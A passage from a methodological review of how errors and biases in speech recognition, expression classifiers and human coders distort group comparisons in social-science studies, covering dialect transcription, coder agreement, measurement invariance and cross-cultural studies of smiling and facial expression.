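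*Automated analysis of spoken language differentiates multiple system atrophy from Parkinson’s disease* reports a word error rate of 37.9 per cent for people with multiple system atrophy, a degenerative disease that severely impairs speech, and less than 15 per cent for people with Parkinson's disease and healthy volunteers. Measures of grammar and phrasing from the automatic transcripts still correlated at more than 0.79 with those from manual transcripts. Many errors swap one word for another of the same type, such as "and" for "an", which leaves a count of grammatical words unchanged. The correlation for sentence length was lower, at 0.60.

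High correlations between the manual and automatic figures are only partly reassuring, because the study compares patient groups. If the recogniser lowered a measure by a similar amount for everyone with multiple system atrophy, the figures could still correlate strongly across all participants even though the difference between the groups was wrong.

### Children with and without siblings

As described earlier, once Gautheron and colleagues corrected for errors in two programs' labels of day-long recordings of children, both sets of labels indicated that siblings reduce the speech a child hears from adults. The correction also changed a more basic result. In either program's raw labels, children without siblings appeared to hear about 40 per cent fewer utterances from other children than those with siblings did. After correction, the figure was about 67 per cent. Gautheron and colleagues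 find the larger figure far more plausible, because siblings should be the main source of other children's speech in these families.

The two programs' uncorrected figures agreed but were much too low, so a researcher who ran both as a check would have become more confident in the wrong answer.

Correction also increased the estimate of how fast children's speech grows with age. The programs had probably counted some adult speech as the child's, and adult speech changes less as the child gets older. But correction did not settle whether children talk more on days when adults talk more to them. The data from both programs showed that they do, but the estimated size of the effect differed between the programs both before and after correction.

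This is weaker evidence than a direct comparison with human coding. People had coded only 0.23 per cent of the 11,200 hours, too little to estimate any of these effects without the programs' labels, so the corrected figures depend on a statistical model of how the programs err. Two members of the team disclose that they helped to develop one of the programs. A much more accurate version of that program has since appeared, and the size of the distortions may not be the same with the new version.

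### Differences in the clinic that nobody has checked

In many studies, researchers report a difference between groups based on recordings that nobody coded by hand. Chen, Bedmutha and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Automated Detection of Biased Social Signals*, asked whether doctors behave differently towards White and non-White patients. They had audio of 782 primary care visits from 2002 to 2006. A trained observer had rated 91 of them, in three-minute segments, on qualities such as warmth, attentiveness and dominance. The team turned each rating into "high" or "low", trained classifiers to predict it from transcripts, and ran them on the other 691 visits. The classifiers rated doctors as warmer, more engaged and more attentive with White patients, and also more dominant.

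Chen and colleagues tested for uneven errors, which could have produced such a result. Whisper's average word error rate was 51 per cent for 75 White patients and 44 per cent for 16 non-White patients, but the difference was not significant. The classifiers' predictions for the hand-coded visits did not differ significantly by race either. The team concluded that the software's performance could not account for the group differences in the uncoded visits.

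The tests cannot support so firm a conclusion. With 16 or 17 non-White patients, a large gap could easily go undetected. For attentiveness, the 95 per cent interval ran from 34 points more "high" labels for non-White patients to 9 points more for White patients. The second test also compared how often the classifier gave "high" labels for each group without measuring how often it was wrong, so it could not separate classifier bias from a real difference in behaviour. In those hand-coded visits, the classifier labelled doctors attentive and engaged somewhat more often with non-White patients, the opposite of the pattern in the other 691 visits.

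There are other reasons to doubt the result. The classifiers' accuracy averaged 90 per cent, but for seven of the signals fewer than one segment in ten was "high", so a program that always answered "low" would do about as well on those. Given one high and one low segment, the classifiers ranked the pair correctly 76 per cent of the time. The paper also cites earlier research that found doctors more dominant with Black patients, not with White ones. One published z-score of 0.49 has a p-value of 0.047, when the usual value would be about 0.62. The doctors may well have been warmer to White patients. Coding a few dozen of the 135 uncoded visits by non-White patients, and a similar number by White patients, would show how far to trust the result.

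Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding disparities*, ran four speech recognisers on conversations between nurses and patients at home in New York. They then ran the automatic and human transcripts through a standard program that counts words in psychological categories. All four recognisers were less accurate for Black patients, and there were significant discrepancies in the counts for emotion, social life and drives. A study of how patients express feelings to nurses might therefore find a racial difference that depends on the recogniser. Even the best recogniser had error rates of 65 per cent on filler words and 64 per cent on repetitions, which researchers use as signs of cognitive impairment. The evidence on race is slight because the human transcripts covered only five Black and five White patients.

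### Hand coding from automatic transcripts

Errors in automatic transcription can affect a study's results even when people make all the judgements. Kadoma, Shrivastava and Naaman (2026), in *Lost in Transcription*, showed 207 American crowdworkers talks by speakers with various accents, with subtitles that were either accurate or full of errors. Viewers who saw the faulty subtitles rated the speakers and their talks lower. When the subtitles were equally bad, the drop in ratings was similar across accents. But in practice speech recognisers make more errors on some accents, so speakers with those accents would get lower ratings. A laboratory that gives its raters automatic subtitles or transcripts to work from could therefore create a difference between groups even if the raters are unprejudiced.

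Sometimes the transcript contains words nobody said, so coders have nothing real to judge. *A Validation Framework for Automated Transcription in Social Science* describes an audit of a pardon hearing in Connecticut, which the auditors transcribed with a small version of Whisper. Over 87 segments, the average word error rate was 40.4 per cent and the median 18.9, because a minority of very bad segments pulled the average up. Four segments contained invented text. In one, Whisper printed the same English sentence dozens of times while an applicant addressed the board in Spanish, and nothing in the transcript marked the sentence as false.

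The auditors propose that social scientists report transcription quality as routinely as they report agreement between coders. They would accept segments with error rates below 10 per cent for most purposes, review some of those between 10 and 25 per cent, transcribe the rest again, and exclude any with invented text. Applying the last rule to the Spanish segment would remove the applicant's words and keep the board's, so a study of who gets heard at these hearings would lose the speech it was about. Transcribing the segment by hand would avoid that.

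### Why there are so few cases

Among studies of recorded conversation, the tutoring study and the work on children's recordings seem to be the only ones in which a substantive group difference changed when researchers replaced or corrected the software's output. Ezema and colleagues believed their study was the first to connect racial bias in speech recognition to bias in a later classification step. Classifier errors also changed the results in work on written material, such as the reanalysis of toxic comments and the study of hostile political dialogue described earlier.

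The main reason is that most studies have no human coding to compare with, and checking whether software changed a finding means doing by hand some of the work it was meant to save. Four teams took three years to annotate 20 hours of the recordings that Gautheron and colleagues used. The review of text classifiers described earlier found that even researchers who code a sample by hand rarely report more than an accuracy figure.

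Another obstacle is missing information about the people in the recordings. Ezema and colleagues could compare tutors because the tutors had given their race, but they had no such data on the pupils, whose speech may be just as unevenly transcribed. Even when the information exists, many datasets are too small for a comparison. Cheong, Spitale and Gunes report in *It's not Fair!* that typically 30 to 40 per cent of papers at a leading conference on computer analysis of emotion in 2019, 2021 and 2022 used small datasets, which they defined as fewer than 40 people or 500 samples. They showed that a bias analysis can be done on such a dataset, using their own recordings of well-being coaching with 11 participants, three of whom were not White.

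## Whether human coders are a fairer standard

The tutoring study judged Whisper and its classifier against human codes. Like most accuracy figures for classifiers, its results assume that the human coders were right. If human coders misjudge some groups, software that disagrees with them may be fairer than its score suggests, and software that agrees with them may be less fair.

### Tired coders and steady software

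Human coders tire and drift, as noted earlier, and Burgess, Culpin and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the efficacy of an automated facial coding software*, add that what a coder has just watched can bias the next judgement. Laboratories can limit drift, but this takes many hours of training and checking that a classifier does not need. In *Three tests of the Vulnerability-Stress-Adaptation Model*, 16 coders trained for 10 hours a week for three months, about 2,000 hours in total, before they coded any data. They then spent two more hours a week checking that their standards had not slipped.

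Software's consistency is useful only if it can detect what it is coding. Burgess and colleagues ran the commercial program FaceReader on 65 videos from head-mounted cameras that 27 parents wore while feeding or playing with their babies at home. It found a face only about a quarter of the time, partly because of poor lighting and hidden faces. Pairs of human coders agreed 87 to 93 per cent of the time on the same videos. In an earlier validation, FaceReader had labelled 88 per cent of expressions correctly, compared with 85 per cent for human coders. So whether people or software perform better depends heavily on the recordings.

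The more serious criticism of human coders is that they judge the same act differently depending on who performs it. Fatigue and drift do not explain such differences between groups.

### Anger in Black faces

Some of the best-known evidence comes from trainee teachers. Halberstadt, Castro and colleagues (2018), in *Preservice Teachers' Racialized Emotion Recognition, Anger Bias, and Hostility Attributions*, asked 40 of them to name the emotions in 20 photographs of Black and White faces. The trainees were more likely to see anger in Black faces than in White ones. They also watched videos of boys misbehaving and rated how hostile the behaviour was on a five-point scale, giving an average of 3.37 for Black boys and 2.12 for White boys. But the videos showed only four boys, so some of that difference may come from how those particular boys behaved.

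In a larger experiment, described in NC State's *Future teachers more likely to view black children as angry* (2020), 178 prospective teachers judged 72 expressions of six emotions on the faces of equal numbers of Black and White children. They mistakenly saw anger more often in Black children than in White children. A researcher who hired these people to code classroom videos would get data that overstated Black pupils' anger.

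Results were more mixed with other observers and photographs. *Masking our emotions* (Li, Rawal and colleagues, 2023) tested 116 adults on photographs of Black and White actors posing six emotions or a neutral face, some with a medical mask added. The adults recognised anger less accurately on Black actors and disgust less accurately on White ones. They wrongly chose "anger" more often for White actors, the reverse of the teachers' mistake, yet they rated Black actors' anger as more intense. They may have hesitated to call a Black actor angry, or the Black actors may have posed anger less clearly.

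Photographs of different people cannot separate those explanations, and there is evidence that the pictures themselves matter. In *The Development of Emotion Recognition Skills from Childhood to Adolescence* (2025), children and teenagers recognised anger at a rate of 0.93 on White faces, 0.90 on African American, 0.84 on Latino and 0.68 on Asian ones. But the rate also varied widely within one ethnic group, from 0.94 for Latino men to 0.75 for Latina women. In *Own Race Eye-Gaze Bias for All Emotional Faces*, 89 observers read neutral, happy, disgusted and fearful expressions better on White faces than on Asian ones. They did better on their own race only with sad faces, so unfamiliarity with other groups cannot explain most of the difference.

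Together, these experiments make it likely that some observers wrongly see anger in Black children, but they do not support a general rule about which groups human coders will misread, or in which direction.

### Coders watching conversations

Coding a conversation is very different from rating a photograph for a second or two, so a closer test is to have coders of different backgrounds watch the same recordings. In *The Effects of Ethnicity on the Cross-Cultural Reliability*, 100 untrained Black and White Americans used a version of the Specific Affect Coding System, a widely used scheme for labelling emotion in conversation, to code videos of couples discussing a conflict. The amount of anger, contempt, belligerence, domineering and neutral behaviour they recorded depended on the combination of the coder's race and the couple's. Earlier work had found that White coders saw Black couples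 as less neutral and more emotional than Black coders did.

A second study using the same coding scheme, *Inter-Observer Agreement and the Effects of Ethnicity on Observational Coding of Affect*, found no tendency for coders to favour their own group. Its only significant result was that White coders recorded more neutral behaviour in White couples than Black coders did.

In *The Effect of Different Cultural Lenses on Reliability and Validity* (2007), European American and Chinese coders also differed systematically in their ratings of qualities such as sensitivity and intrusiveness, though both groups rated the same 755 minutes of Chinese immigrant parents having dinner with their toddlers.

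*Observed parenting behavior with teens* is more reassuring. Among 163 African American and 168 European American families, four measures of parenting based on observers' ratings had the same statistical structure in both groups. Such a test can detect an item that works differently for one group, but it would miss observers who rated every item a little more harshly for Black parents, because that would look the same as a real difference in parenting.

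### Court reporters and African American English

Transcription seems less open to prejudice than rating hostility, since there is a right answer. In *Testifying While Black*, Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues (2019) tested transcription by 27 court reporters, the stenographers who produce the official record of a trial. The 27 were a third of Philadelphia's official pool. Nine native speakers of African American English read out sentences taken from real speech, and the reporters heard each sentence twice, followed by ten seconds of silence. The reporters said the sound was better than they were used to in court.

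The reporters transcribed 82.9 per cent of the words correctly, against the 95 per cent that their certification requires, and got 59.5 per cent of the sentences entirely right. "He a delivery man" became "he's Larry, man". Jones and colleagues found that the errors changed who was involved, what happened, when or where in 31 per cent of the transcriptions. They also asked the reporters to paraphrase each sentence in classroom English, and on average 33 per cent of the paraphrases were correct. Some reporters wrote down every word correctly and still misunderstood the sentence.

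The 95 per cent standard comes from a certification test based mainly on how lawyers and judges speak. The reporters fell short of that standard, but this does not show how much worse they would do on African American English than on matched sentences in mainstream English. Walker (2026), in *Evidence and Assessing Verbatim Transcription Quality of Black English*, compared the two varieties directly using private transcription services. Both human and AI transcribers made more mistakes on Black English than on Standard American English, and the mistakes often changed legally important meanings.

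Hiring coders of the same race as the participants may not solve the problem. About a quarter of the Philadelphia reporters were Black, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Are Philly court reporters accurate with black dialect?* (2019) reports that they paraphrased better than their colleagues but did not transcribe more accurately. Jones suggested to the newspaper that some may have moved in different social circles from the speakers, or regarded the dialect as improper. In a small extra test of seven lawyers, the Black lawyers did much better than the others. A laboratory needs coders who know the dialect, and it has to test for that directly.

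Even competent transcribers differ. *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts* (Heuser, Kendall and colleagues, 2024) compares four human transcripts of the same ten hours of African American English. One came from linguists who knew the dialect and the other three from commercial services. Word error rates between the human transcripts were 10 to 20 per cent. Many of the differences were matters of style, such as whether to write down "um", false starts and repeated words. Dialect grammar was the second largest of the three categories of difference examined.

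The choice of transcript also changed the scores of speech recognisers by about 5 percentage points. That is much smaller than the 16-point racial gap in the 2020 audit, which removed filler words before scoring, but about as large as some of the gaps in newer systems. Whether an audit of spontaneous speech finds a gap could therefore depend on who made the reference transcript.

### Why agreement does not rule out bias

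Researchers usually defend their hand coding by reporting how well the coders agree. Suppose two pairs of coders each watch 100 clips of group A and 100 of group B, and the person is angry in 20 clips from each group. In the invented results below, the first pair make no mistakes about group A, but both coders see anger in the same 12 calm clips of group B. The second pair make random mistakes, so each coder misses about four angry clips per group and labels about four calm ones as angry.

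| Coders | Kappa, group B | Anger recorded, group A | Anger recorded, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared bias | 1.00 | 20% | 32% |
| Random mistakes | 0.56 | 20% | 20% |

Many journals would be happier with the first pair, who have invented a difference of 12 points.

Coders are likely to share a bias when they have similar backgrounds or have trained together. In *How Long?*, a 2025 comparison of ways to code nonverbal behaviour, five coders reached reliabilities of 0.82 for gaze, 0.84 for nods and 0.92 for smiles. All five were women, and 92 per cent of the people they coded were White. The reliabilities show that the five applied the same standard, but not whether men or coders from another culture would have applied it too. Training makes a shared bias harder to detect, because it teaches coders to match someone else's scores, including any bias in them.

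Low agreement between human coders causes a different problem. *Automated analysis of facial emotions in subjects with cognitive impairment* (Jiang, Seyedi and colleagues, 2022) reports that two human annotators agreed on only 60.7 per cent of the test photographs in AffectNet, the collection that many expression classifiers learn from. The paper's own classifier matched the AffectNet labels 63.3 per cent of the time. The labels are too weak a reference for this result to show that the classifier is as good as a person.

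A rough calculation shows why. Suppose that each annotator chooses the right one of AffectNet's eight labels with the same probability, p, and that their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the other seven. They agree when both are right or when both make the same mistake:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)² / 7

An agreement of 0.607 then implies that each annotator is right about 77 per cent of the time. A perfect classifier would score only about 77 per cent against one annotator's labels, because the annotator's mistakes would count as the classifier's errors. If the annotators tend to make the same mistakes, each is right less often than that, and a classifier that had learned those mistakes could outscore a perfect one.

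### What a classifier inherits

The main reply to the claim that machines are fairer is that a classifier learns its labellers' prejudices. Renier and colleagues cite a recruitment program that Amazon abandoned after it learned from its training data to prefer men. If the prospective teachers in the experiments above had labelled children's faces, a classifier trained on their labels could learn to report anger more readily for Black children without anyone intending it.

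The usual fairness test compares a classifier's accuracy across groups. This measures only agreement with the human annotators, so even a large test would not reveal their biases. Jiang and colleagues found no significant differences in their classifier's accuracy across six skin tones, but their test was also small for the darkest tone. Accuracy for that group was 58.6 per cent, but it contained fewer than 30 of the 3,446 photographs, so the test had little chance of detecting a gap.

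Transcription has a similar problem. Heuser and colleagues, most of whom work for the transcription company Rev, found that Rev's speech recogniser and its human transcribers produced the most similar transcripts. The recogniser had been trained on transcripts by people who followed the same style guide. The guide's instruction to "use English grammar conventions while maintaining the integrity of what was spoken" leaves it unclear whether transcribers should add "is" to "he a delivery man". If they do, a recogniser trained on their transcripts may learn to add it too.

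Automation also changes how a bias spreads. When ten people code a study, their prejudices differ, and their disagreements can alert the researcher to a problem. A classifier trained on their labels turns those disagreements into a single rule, which it applies to every recording. Laboratories that use the same classifier will reproduce each other's errors, so a successful replication will be weaker evidence than it appears.

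### People, specialised classifiers and general-purpose models

Trained human coders can use context, cope with bad lighting and explain their decisions. But they are slow, and their biases are hard to measure because they remember what they have already seen. A specialised classifier is quick and consistent, but it can inherit bias from its labels and from earlier steps such as face detection.

General-purpose multimodal models, which accept video, sound and text, work more like a newly hired coder because they need only a recording and a codebook. This removes the bias inherited from the study's own training labels, but the model may still apply the codebook term "hostile" in the sense most common in its training data.

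There is still little evidence on how well these models code social behaviour. Pipal and colleagues' comparison of six models, described earlier, used news and other videos and tested agreement with human coders, which cannot reveal a bias that models and coders share. The closest evidence on differences between groups of speakers is the AffCom lab's test of language models on sentiment in speech, where even the best models showed gaps by gender and race. No published study seems to have given a multimodal model recordings of meetings or lessons with a codebook and then reported its accuracy by race, accent or culture.

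A researcher can test these models for bias by submitting the same transcript several times, changing only the speaker's name, and counting how often the code changes. This is much harder with human coders, who would notice the repetition. However, the test covers only what the name suggests about a speaker, and a model might still respond differently to an accent or a face.

### Separating human bias from machine bias

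When software and human coders disagree more about one group than another, either could be at fault. Researchers can find out which by adding information that does not depend on the coders' judgement, or by varying who the coders are.

The simplest way to check whether coders' backgrounds affect their judgements is to have coders from several backgrounds code the same recordings. Suppose White coders see anger in 30 per cent of Black participants' clips and 20 per cent of White participants' clips, while Black coders see it in 22 and 18 per cent. The racial gap is 10 points for White coders and 4 for Black coders, so 6 points of the White coders' gap depend on who is coding. The remaining 4 could be a real difference or a bias that both groups share. A classifier trained on labels from eight of these White coders and two of the Black ones would learn a gap of about 9 points, so its results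 would depend partly on who labelled the training data.

Another option is to have some coders work from an accurate transcript and others from the full recording. If Black participants seem more hostile only to coders who can see and hear them, the difference must come from the voices and faces. The coders could be prejudiced, or the participants' tone could really have been hostile. A transcript also does not hide dialect, since the grammar remains unless a transcriber has standardised it.

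Staged recordings avoid much of this uncertainty. Actors from different groups perform the same script, with the same number of smiles, interruptions and sharp remarks, so the researcher knows the right answer before coding begins. If the human coders find every smile but the software misses more of those by Black actors, the software is at fault. Coders who rate the same remark as more hostile when a Black actor delivers it are themselves at fault, and any classifier trained on their labels needs the same test. The court reporter study worked on this principle, using written sentences as the reference instead of a listener's judgement. But no two people perform a line identically, so a study needs several actors in each group. A classifier may also handle acted speech better than ordinary talk.

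Researchers can also ask participants about their own feelings and intentions. Renier and colleagues mention software trained to predict how satisfied a call centre's clients were, with the clients' own ratings as the reference. A team studying meetings could ask each participant afterwards whether they had felt angry, ignored or confused, and compare the answers with both the human and the automated codes. People may not admit to anger, though, and some groups may use the ends of a rating scale more readily than others. Self-reports are also no use for studying behaviour that people barely notice in themselves, such as nodding.

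## Whether an expression means the same thing across cultures

The sections on speech, faces and gaze covered whether classifiers work equally well on every group. Comparing groups also depends on whether a movement means the same thing in each, which accuracy figures cannot measure.

### A perfect detector and an invalid comparison

In its exact form, measurement invariance means that people who have the same amount of a quality have the same chance of getting each score, whatever their group:

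P(score | quality, group) = P(score | quality)

Suppose a study uses smiling to measure friendliness, and its software never misses a smile or reports a false one. Suppose too that the researchers somehow know how friendly each person really is, on a scale from 1 to 7. In three invented cultures, the share of time people spend smiling depends on friendliness as follows:

| Culture | Smiling time (%) | At friendliness 4 | At friendliness 5 |
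|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 + 5 × friendliness | 30% | 35% |
| B | 4 + 5 × friendliness | 24% | 29% |
| C | 22 + 2 × friendliness | 30% | 32% |

People in B smile 6 points less than equally friendly people in A, perhaps because they think a serious face is polite at work. A researcher who compared the averages would conclude that people in A are friendlier. Comparing gains would still work for A and B, because one extra step of friendliness adds 5 points in both, but it would not work for C, where a step adds only 2 points. A training course that made everyone one step friendlier would appear to work two and a half times as well in A as in C.

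Psychologists say that A and B have metric invariance, meaning equal slopes, but not scalar invariance, which also requires equal intercepts. Comparing averages requires both. The distortion looks just like the effect of a biased classifier, but hand-coding the smiles would produce the same table.

Friendliness cannot be observed directly, so researchers test invariance with several indicators at once, such as smiles, warm remarks and a partner's ratings. If one group smiles less than another but matches it on every other indicator, smiling is probably related to friendliness differently in that group. The test cannot detect a shift that affects every indicator equally. The parenting study described in the previous section had the same limit.

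### When the software breaks invariance

A classifier that outputs an emotion word can itself violate measurement invariance. In *The cross-race effect in automatic facial expression recognition violates measurement invariance*, Li, Yeh and Huang (2023) tested FaceReader and the open-source program DeepFace on posed photographs from two collections of White adults and two of Taiwanese adults. All the photographs had good light and a clean background, and human raters had confirmed the labels. Both programs were accurate on the White faces and relatively poor on the Taiwanese ones, especially for negative emotions, even though the researchers had switched FaceReader to its East Asian model for the Taiwanese faces. Happiness was the exception, and Li and colleagues conclude that researchers can still use these programs' happiness scores to compare cultures.

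That conclusion is safe for detecting posed happiness, but photographs of people who smiled on request cannot show whether smiles in conversation reflect happiness equally often in Stockholm and Taipei. The programs may have failed on negative emotions because they were trained on too few East Asian faces, or because the Taiwanese models posed anger with slightly different movements, which human raters recognised and the software missed. If the second explanation is right, the failures partly reflect a cultural difference, but they would appear in a study's results as errors.

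### How viewers judge a smiling person

Krys and colleagues, in *Be Careful Where You Smile*, asked students in 44 cultures to rate photographs of smiling and non-smiling people for honesty and intelligence, and analysed 4,519 responses. Students in China rated smiling people as more intelligent by 0.54 standard deviations and more honest by 0.53. Students in France rated them as slightly less intelligent (−0.16) but more honest (0.23). A researcher would therefore have more reason to treat smiling as a sign that colleagues respect each other's competence in the Chinese sample than in the French one.

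These figures also conflict with a popular generalisation about smiles. *Data-driven psychophysical methods to diversify SIAs and address bias*, a review about artificial characters, contrasts Western societies, where viewers associate broad smiles with competence, with Eastern ones, where viewers may associate them with naivety or mistrust. The Chinese students do not fit that pattern, so adjusting participants' smile scores according to whether they are "Western" or "Eastern" could add an error instead of removing one.

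### From a face back to a feeling

This problem is worse for emotion labels, because nobody can see an emotion. Barrett and colleagues pointed out in their 2019 review that reading an emotion from a face is a reverse inference. It requires P(happiness | smile), the probability that a person is happy given that they are smiling. Experiments that make people happy and then film them measure P(smile | happiness), which can be very different.

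Barrett and colleagues set four conditions for calling a movement the expression of an emotion: the reliability, specificity and generalisability described earlier, and validity, which requires independent evidence that the person had the emotion. For reliability and specificity, they count rates of 70 to 90 per cent as strong support for the common view, 40 to 69 as moderate and 20 to 39 as weak.

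Even a fairly reliable and specific movement can mislead when groups differ in how often they have the emotion. Imagine two companies whose staff scowl in 40 per cent of their angry moments and in 5 per cent of all others, out of concentration or confusion. In 1,000 moments at each company, perfect software would find:

| | Company 1 | Company 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Angry moments | 100 | 20 |
| Scowls during anger | 40 | 8 |
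| Scowls at other times | 45 | 49 |
| Share of scowls that reflect anger | 47% | 14% |

Staff at the first company are angry five times as often as staff at the second, but they scowl only 1.5 times as often (85 scowls against 57). Anger and scowling are related in the same way at both companies. Only the frequency of anger differs, and that is what the researcher wants to find out.

Barrett and colleagues advise researchers to use plain descriptions, such as "smile" instead of "expression of happiness", unless all four conditions hold. The validity condition is the hardest to meet because there is no bodily signature of an emotion to check a face against. In anger, for example, the skin's electrical conductance may rise, fall or stay the same. Researchers therefore rely on what participants report or on what the experimenter expected them to feel. Poor reports weaken the measured link between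 face and feeling even where the real link is strong, so a defender of universal expressions can fairly argue that some of the variation in the review is noise in the measurement of emotion. The burden of proof still falls on anyone who labels a stranger's face "angry", because they have no better measurement.

### What defenders of universal expressions answer

Much of the older evidence comes from matching tasks, in which people look at a posed face and choose a word from a list. Barrett, writing for general readers, says Westerners choose the expected word about 85 per cent of the time and people in Eastern cultures less often. Barrett argues that this evidence disappears when experimenters change the task slightly. A list helps people guess, since they can rule out the words that fit worst.

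Matsumoto, a psychologist who has studied expression across cultures for decades, argues that people make the same expressions in real settings when something provokes an emotion, and that people blind from birth, who cannot have copied them, do so too. Keltner, replying to Barrett's articles in the press, says Darwin never claimed that all facial expressions were universal, only a specific set that he had studied.

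The defenders expect cultures like A and B in the friendliness table, where the same feeling produces the same movement but local norms make it stronger or weaker. Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024), in *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, found something close to this when they compared viewers in North America, Europe and Japan. A summary by Hume AI, which employs several of the researchers and sells expression-measuring software, reports that the groups described similar emotional experiences but that joy, amusement and disgust showed more strongly on North American faces. If that is right, comparing average joy scores within a mixed team will overstate how much more the Americans enjoyed the meeting.

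Two further studies found a moderate number of facial expressions with similar meanings across cultures. Srinivasan and Martinez (2018), in *Cross-Cultural and Cultural-Specific Production and Perception of Facial Expressions of Emotion*, searched photographs from many cultures for the 16,384 combinations that 14 facial movements allow. Only 35 combinations conveyed emotion across cultures, and another 8 did so in some cultures only. To avoid relying on one culture's labels, Brooks, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, had 5,833 people in six countries imitate faces from 4,659 photographs and rate, in their own language, what each expression conveyed. Using a neural network, they identified 28 distinct kinds of expression, 21 of which had strongly similar meanings in all six countries. These findings concern what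 observers think a face means, and observers in every culture could agree and still misread the person.

### Smiles in 12 countries, then 31

Defenders and critics both want large-scale evidence from ordinary behaviour, which only automated coding can supply. The best known attempt is McDuff, Girard and el Kaliouby's *Large-Scale Observational Evidence of Cross-Cultural Differences in Facial Behavior* (2017), the study of 740,984 people mentioned earlier. It used webcams to film people watching television advertisements, some at home and some in market research facilities. Besides more frequent brow furrowing in individualist countries, it found that people in individualist countries smiled more in the facilities, while people in collectivist countries smiled more at home.

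False alarms alone could produce the brow result. If people everywhere furrowed their brows 5 per cent of the time, and the software raised false alarms in 3 per cent of the remaining frames in individualist countries but 1 per cent in collectivist ones, the measured rates would differ by about 2 points. The smiling result is harder to attribute to software error. Software that missed more smiles on some countries' faces, but did so equally in both settings, could not reverse the difference between the settings. The error would also have to vary with the setting, for example because the lighting or the camera differed.

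Girard and McDuff's *Historical heterogeneity predicts smiling* extended the work to 866,726 people in 31 countries, using only recordings from the facilities. Average smiling ranged from 1.7 per cent of the time in Indonesia to 12.5 per cent in the United States. Uneven detection is very unlikely to explain the whole difference. If Americans and Indonesians smiled equally often, and false alarms were negligible, the software would have to miss at least six of every seven Indonesian smiles.

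Girard and McDuff's main finding is much more vulnerable to detector error. People smiled more in countries whose present population descends from migrants from many places, and smiling was about one percentage point higher in a country with twice as many places of origin. A one-point difference in the detector's false-alarm rate would produce almost exactly the same gap. To create the whole pattern, the false-alarm rate would also have to follow migration history. That is less likely, but it could happen if the software had learned mostly from faces in countries with similar migration histories. Girard and McDuff tested the detector on 1,333 people and found an intraclass correlation with human coders of 0.83 for each person's total smiling, but they reported results only for the whole group, not for each country.

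Other features of the design could also produce differences between countries. Participants watched advertisements from their own country, and some countries may make funnier ones. Each participant watched between one and ten advertisements and was scored on the one during which they smiled most, so a country whose participants watched more would tend to score higher. The researchers also included only people whose faces the software could track in more than half of the frames.

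Girard and McDuff question whether smiles mean the same thing across cultures. Earlier research suggests that people smile to show goodwill in societies with a long history of immigration, and to assert status in more homogeneous ones. People have little reason to assert status while watching advertisements, so a competitive task might have produced a different ranking. A company that measured warmth by counting smiles in negotiations would face the same problem, because some of those smiles might be meant to assert status.

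### Sixteen expressions in 144 countries

In *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, Cowen and Keltner (2020) examined whether people make the same faces in the same situations. They used a neural network to score 16 expressions, including awe, amusement and triumph, in six million public videos from 144 countries. Separate programs identified the setting, such as a wedding, a sporting event or fireworks. The researchers calculated how strongly each expression was associated with each setting in each of 12 world regions, then compared the regions' patterns.

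*Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe* (Cowen and Prasad, 2021) reports that the regions studied shared about 70 per cent of the associations between facial expressions and settings, and that neighbouring regions resembled each other most. Keltner told Yasmin Anwar of UC Berkeley that the result supports Darwin's theory of universal expression. The figure does not mean that 70 per cent of people make the same face when they feel awe.

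This design is less affected by uneven accuracy than a comparison of averages. If the network found only half as many awe faces in one region as elsewhere, that region's fireworks videos would still show more awe than its other videos, so the association would be weaker but still present. Errors concentrated in some regions would mostly make those regions look more different than they are, and might account for part of the 30 per cent that the regions did not share.

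Errors common to all regions are the greater danger, because they make cultures look more alike than they are. If dim light and an upturned head led the network to report awe, it would report awe at fireworks displays in every region. The team partly guarded against the labels for faces and settings influencing each other by repeating the analysis on three million other videos, identifying the setting only from titles and descriptions. This prevents a face from influencing the label for the setting, but the setting could still have influenced the label for the face when people labelled the training clips. They saw the whole video with one face highlighted, so someone who noticed a stadium might have been more likely to choose "triumph".

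Barrett discussed the network's training in a comment that Nature published with the study. The network had learned to reproduce people's judgements about emotion, which are themselves inferences. The raters were English speakers in India, and the researchers gave them no definitions or examples because they wanted the impressions of an average person. Such a network can show that a face which one population calls "awe" appears at similar events around the world, but not that the person felt awe. It also cannot detect an expression that exists in one culture but fits none of the raters' 28 categories.

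Cowen and Prasad report that the network performed consistently across the demographic groups in an existing test collection. That check used about 1,500 images for the 16 expressions the network handled best, or fewer than 100 per expression before dividing them by group. A sample that small could reveal a large failure but not a moderate difference between groups. The check also compared the network with labels of the same kind, so it could not test what the expressions meant.

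### Pauses, eye contact and nods

Researchers who study groups often code behaviour that seems more neutral than a facial expression, such as how long people pause before answering, but the usual pause also varies between languages. In *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation*, Stivers, Enfield and colleagues (2009) timed answers to yes-or-no questions in ten languages. Speakers of all ten kept gaps short, and the same factors sped up or slowed down their answers. But the average gap ranged from 7 milliseconds in Japanese to 469 in Danish.

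A study that counted any pause over 400 milliseconds as hesitation would label the average Danish answer hesitant. A study that counted any overlap as an interruption would mislabel many Japanese answers, because the average gap in Japanese is near zero and many answers begin before the question ends. Comparing each pause or overlap with the norm for that language avoids both mistakes, but it requires precise timing. Diarization programs typically miss a third of a second at the edges of turns, which is most of the difference between the Japanese and Danish averages.

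People from different cultures can interpret the same eye contact differently. *Attention to Eye Contact in the West and East* (Akechi, Senju and colleagues, 2013) compared Finnish and Japanese adults' reactions to a face looking straight at them. Their heart rates responded similarly, but the Japanese participants judged the face to be angrier, less approachable and less pleasant. A program that scores engagement by how much a pupil looks at the teacher would give a low score to a pupil who looks away out of politeness, even if it tracked the eyes accurately. Other measures based on gaze, such as visual dominance, have the same problem.

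Nods are ambiguous even within one culture, since they can mean "I agree" or only "go on". This matters more when groups differ in how often they signal that they are listening, as Japanese speakers seem to in the phone call research described earlier. If Japanese listeners also nod more for this reason, a program that coded every nod as agreement would report more consensus in a Tokyo meeting than in a Chicago one, even if both groups agreed equally often. A researcher could test this by checking what the nodders went on to say or vote for. If nods predict agreement in Chicago but not in Tokyo, they are a valid measure of agreement only in Chicago.

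### The European ban on inferring emotion at work and school

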